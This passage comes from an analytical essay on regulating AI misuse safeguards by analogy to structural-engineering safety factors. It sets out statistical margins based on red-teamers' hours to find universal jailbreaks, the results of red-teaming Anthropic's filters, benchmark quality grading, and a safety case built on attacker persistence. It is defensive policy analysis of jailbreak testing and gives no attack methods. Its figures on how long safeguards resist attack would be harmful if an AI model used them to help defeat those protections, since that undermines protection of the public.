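The scheme also needs a penalty for few tests, like the Eurocode's k. Suppose that testers have the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour they work. The discovery times then follow an exponential distribution, and the log deviation of their average depends only on how many discoveries there were. If this is the only uncertainty in the resistance, and the demand has a log deviation of 0.5, the approximate margins at β = 3.8 are:

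| Discoveries timed | Log deviation of the average time | Required margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 187 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 8.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.7 |

Cunningham and colleagues report four universal jailbreaks against one version of their filters, found after an average of 27 hours, and one against a newer version, found after 100 hours. The newer version may well be stronger, but under this model, one discovery at 100 hours is compatible with a true average between about 33 and 1,950 hours, at 90% confidence.

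Strong safeguards are hard to measure this way, because testers may find no jailbreak to time. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version of Anthropic's filters without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of finding one is the same every hour, this shows with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 570 hours on average. That would meet the 390 hours required in the earlier example but fall far short of 7,600. The calculation also treats 1,700 hours divided among many people as equivalent to 1,700 hours by one determined expert, who would learn along the way.

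A regulator could set lower factors for better evaluations. If the log deviation were 0.5 for the demand and 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 for resistance tests of high, medium and low quality, the margins at β = 3.8 would be 11, 19 and 70. For a 20-hour demand, the developer would have to show 230 hours of resistance in a good test or 1,400 in a poor one, so it would often be cheaper to pay for the better test.

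Someone would have to grade the evaluations. McGregor and colleagues tried this for 26 benchmarks, using a list of 57 ways a benchmark can mislead and 196 measures against them, and found significant weaknesses in all 26. When five reviewers separately checked one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, which the researchers call moderate agreement. Graders could use such a list to identify very poor tests, but developers would dispute borderline grades when a single grade changes the required hours by a factor of up to 3.7.

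Coarse bands would avoid some false precision and make the rule easier to apply, but they cannot compensate for poor measurements. If each band covers a tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 hours, and the resistance must be at least two bands above the demand, the margin is always at least 10. With log deviations of 0.5 and 0.6, a margin of 10 gives a β of 2.9. With log deviations of 1.0 and 1.2, it gives a β of only 1.5, or about a 1 in 14 chance of a shortfall.

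Finally, approvals could expire. If better tools doubled the demand on a released model every six months, an approval that lasted a year would need four times the initial margin, while one that lasted three months would need only 1.4 times. Frequent retesting can therefore partly replace a large factor, an option rarely available for buildings. Expiry works only if the developer can still restrict the model, so a model that anyone can download would need enough margin for as long as people might use it.

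### A safety case for the same model

The alternative to a fixed rule is a separate argument for each model. Clymer and colleagues wrote such an argument, a safety case, for an imaginary developer. It also begins with hours of testing, but it keeps more of the information. Each tester produces a curve showing how many harmful requests they had completed after a given time. Account bans add time to the curve. The developer then combines the curves with an estimate of how long attackers would persist.

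Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and makes three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days for the same chance of success. If 30 of 100 would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5 would persist for 60, the safeguards stop 25 of the 30. The trial scheme replaces this distribution of persistence times with a single number, the demand.

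The developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous trend within a month. In an example simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared suddenly, but the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so correcting it within a month was fast enough. That would be too slow for a harm that an attacker could cause in days.

Under the trial scheme, the model that withstood 200 hours of attack would fail automatically. With a safety case, its developer could argue that hardly anyone would persist for 200 hours, or that identity checks exclude most of those who would. If that were true, the fixed rule would have blocked a useful model for no benefit. But the developer would also choose the estimate of attackers' patience. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They assume, for instance, that attempts are independent and that the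 test requests represent what attackers would ask. They also support several main claims with expert assessment, and a reviewer who disagreed with those experts would have little data to settle the matter.

The two approaches can work together. A regulator could use the safety-case model once, with public estimates of attackers' patience, to derive the demand table for a whole class of models. FEMA P-695 similarly turns many collapse simulations into one value of R. Developers of ordinary models would use the table, and a developer with an unusual model or form of access could submit its own safety case to independent reviewers.

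Neither approach suits a harm that takes only a few successful requests to cause. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify for such harms, because the developer has no time to respond. The trial scheme is also weak here, because the hours a safeguard resists attack no longer matter once the first attacker has the answer and can pass it on.
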